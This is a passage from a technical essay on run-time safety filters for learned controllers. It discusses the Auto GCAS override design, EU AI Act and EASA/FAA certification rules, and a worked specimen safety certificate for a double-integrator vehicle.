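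*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents. That is an impressive improvement on a pilot alone, but one miss in 50 would be far too many if the primary controller relied on the backup every day.

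The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or switch the system off. During early trials on a test F-16, the team let the pilot override the recovery at any time, according to an account on the website of NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. After finding that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height, they revised the test system to ignore the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery and let the pilot only add to the pull-up, within limits. The pilot could still disconnect the system completely with a paddle switch on the control stick. A pilot who does this in the last 1.5 seconds has less than that time to begin another recovery.

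The off switch helped pilots trust Auto GCAS, but they lose its protection if needless interventions lead them to use the switch. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked their requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Because the first two take precedence, Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it needs has failed.

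Auto GCAS predicts one manoeuvre from one state, much as Vats and colleagues do for a fixed policy. Its guarantee therefore does not rest on reachability analysis in the sense of a set computed against worst-case inputs. If the model were exact and the end point safe, a clear path would prove that the current state is safe. But the prediction does not cover every gust, modelling error or pilot input, so the system relies on buffers to allow for them. Hobbs and colleagues class it as a trajectory-prediction monitor, and use a separate category, *reach-tube* monitors, for designs that check a whole set of possible futures.

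### European and American rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

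Article 14 neither requires reachability evidence nor prescribes a method for showing that a halt is safe. For a moving vehicle, whether a halt is safe is partly a reachability question. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so interrupting its automation is safe only if the pilot or a backup can take over from the current state. If a safety filter itself counts as a high-risk AI system, the operator's right to override it also conflicts with its guarantee, which lapses once the operator overrides the filter.

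The Act affects aviation indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. In response, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists the questions that a regulator should ask an applicant. They cover the boundaries of the operating conditions, the evidence for normal, abnormal and extreme cases, and the detection of declining performance after approval. EASA wants a workable human role, including override and recovery, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Evidence on reaction times and displays would be directly relevant to whether the human role is workable. The paper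 does not mention reachability analysis.

EASA's concept papers give more detailed guidance. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA calls it a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comment in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, which is used to train many learned controllers, and also covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent.

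Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and will exclude machine learning from items at design assurance levels A and B, the two most demanding. A controller whose error could crash an aircraft would normally be assigned one of those levels. A learned component also receives no reduction in level just for being part of a larger system. This makes the argument for run-time assurance harder to use, though it leaves open whether an independent monitor and backup could justify assigning the policy a lower level in the first place.

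EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help to assess a learned model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour against key certification objectives, but it recommends no particular method or tool. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe run-time monitors and formal analysis of neural networks as methods being explored. An applicant could therefore propose a reachability result, but neither source shows that EASA would accept it as sufficient.

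The American regulator, the FAA, starts from individual applications. Under its 2024 roadmap, it favours existing safety processes and begins with low-risk uses of models that stay fixed after deployment. Where existing methods do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement, for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins Aerospace documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The function was at level D, the second-lowest, and the pilot made every decision. The agreement is therefore weak precedent for a network that moves the controls, and it does not establish that the FAA accepts reachability evidence.

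Run-time assurance is more formally recognized in industry standards. Hobbs and colleagues report that the standards body ASTM published the first standard for its use in unmanned aircraft, and that a later version allows a wider range of filters. For cars, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 German law that requires automated vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system and sets rules for unavoidable harm. They argue that applying the law requires a formal way to determine whether a collision was avoidable. Reachability analysis could provide one, but this is their interpretation, and the law does not prescribe the method.

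### A specimen certificate

The double integrator is simple enough to show what a complete certificate could contain. A learned policy drives the vehicle, and the operator's input adds to the automation's. A monitor checks each input the policy proposes, and the backup pushes as hard as it can away from the threatened limit. The certificate might read:

*From every state in S, the vehicle's position and speed stay between −5 and 5, whatever the learned policy proposes, as long as the filter is active and the assumptions below hold. The guarantee lapses during a complete override. It resumes when the filter is active again and the vehicle is in S.*

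The automation can brake at 2.9 or more and the operator can oppose it with up to 2, leaving net braking of at least 0.9. For a vehicle moving right, S therefore consists of the permitted states with x2² ≤ 1.8(5 − x1), and the condition for moving left mirrors this. S covers 57 per cent of the constraint set.

| Part | Assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The acceleration is the sum of the two inputs | Tests across both input ranges, including an operator who opposes the automation |
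| Automation's authority | Between 2.9 and 3 in either direction | Measurements with worn parts, full load and the worst permitted surface |
| Operator's authority | At most 2 in either direction | A physical limit on the pedals, or behavioural data that support a weaker, statistical guarantee |
| Sensors | Errors of at most 0.05 in position and speed | Comparison with an independent reference, and tests of fault detection |
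| Timing | A decision every 0.1 time units that takes effect at once | Worst-case timing of the installed computer and actuators |
| Constraint set | The limits cover every failure that matters | A hazard analysis and records of past incidents |
| Operating conditions | A dry, level track | Tests showing that the vehicle detects when these conditions no longer hold |
| Safe set | The formula for S is correct | The stopping-distance proof or, for a larger system, a stated grade of guarantee |
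| Monitor, backup and switching | The software carries out the verified design | Software verification at the level that the worst failure demands |
| Learned policy | Its commands reach the actuators only through the monitor | Tests for any other path, and a record of how often the backup takes over |
| Override | The operator can tell who has control, and the filter resumes only in S | Trials with operators that include accidental overrides and failed handbacks |

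The allowances for error determine how early the monitor must act. Suppose the policy lets the vehicle coast to the right at a measured speed of 3. With braking of exactly 3, perfect sensors and continuous checks, the backup could take over as late as position 0.5. The weaker brakes move this limit back to 0, and the sensor errors move it to −0.22. The operator may also accelerate at 2 during the 0.1 time units before the next decision, so the backup must take over by position −1.23.

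The engineer can retrain the policy without recomputing S, but new brakes, sensors or monitor software require fresh evidence for the corresponding rows. The certificate is most sensitive to the operator's authority. If the pedals can command 3 instead of 2, the net braking becomes −0.1 and S is empty. Filtering the operator's input as well would restore about 86 per cent of the constraint set, but the operator could then overrule the automation only by switching the filter off.
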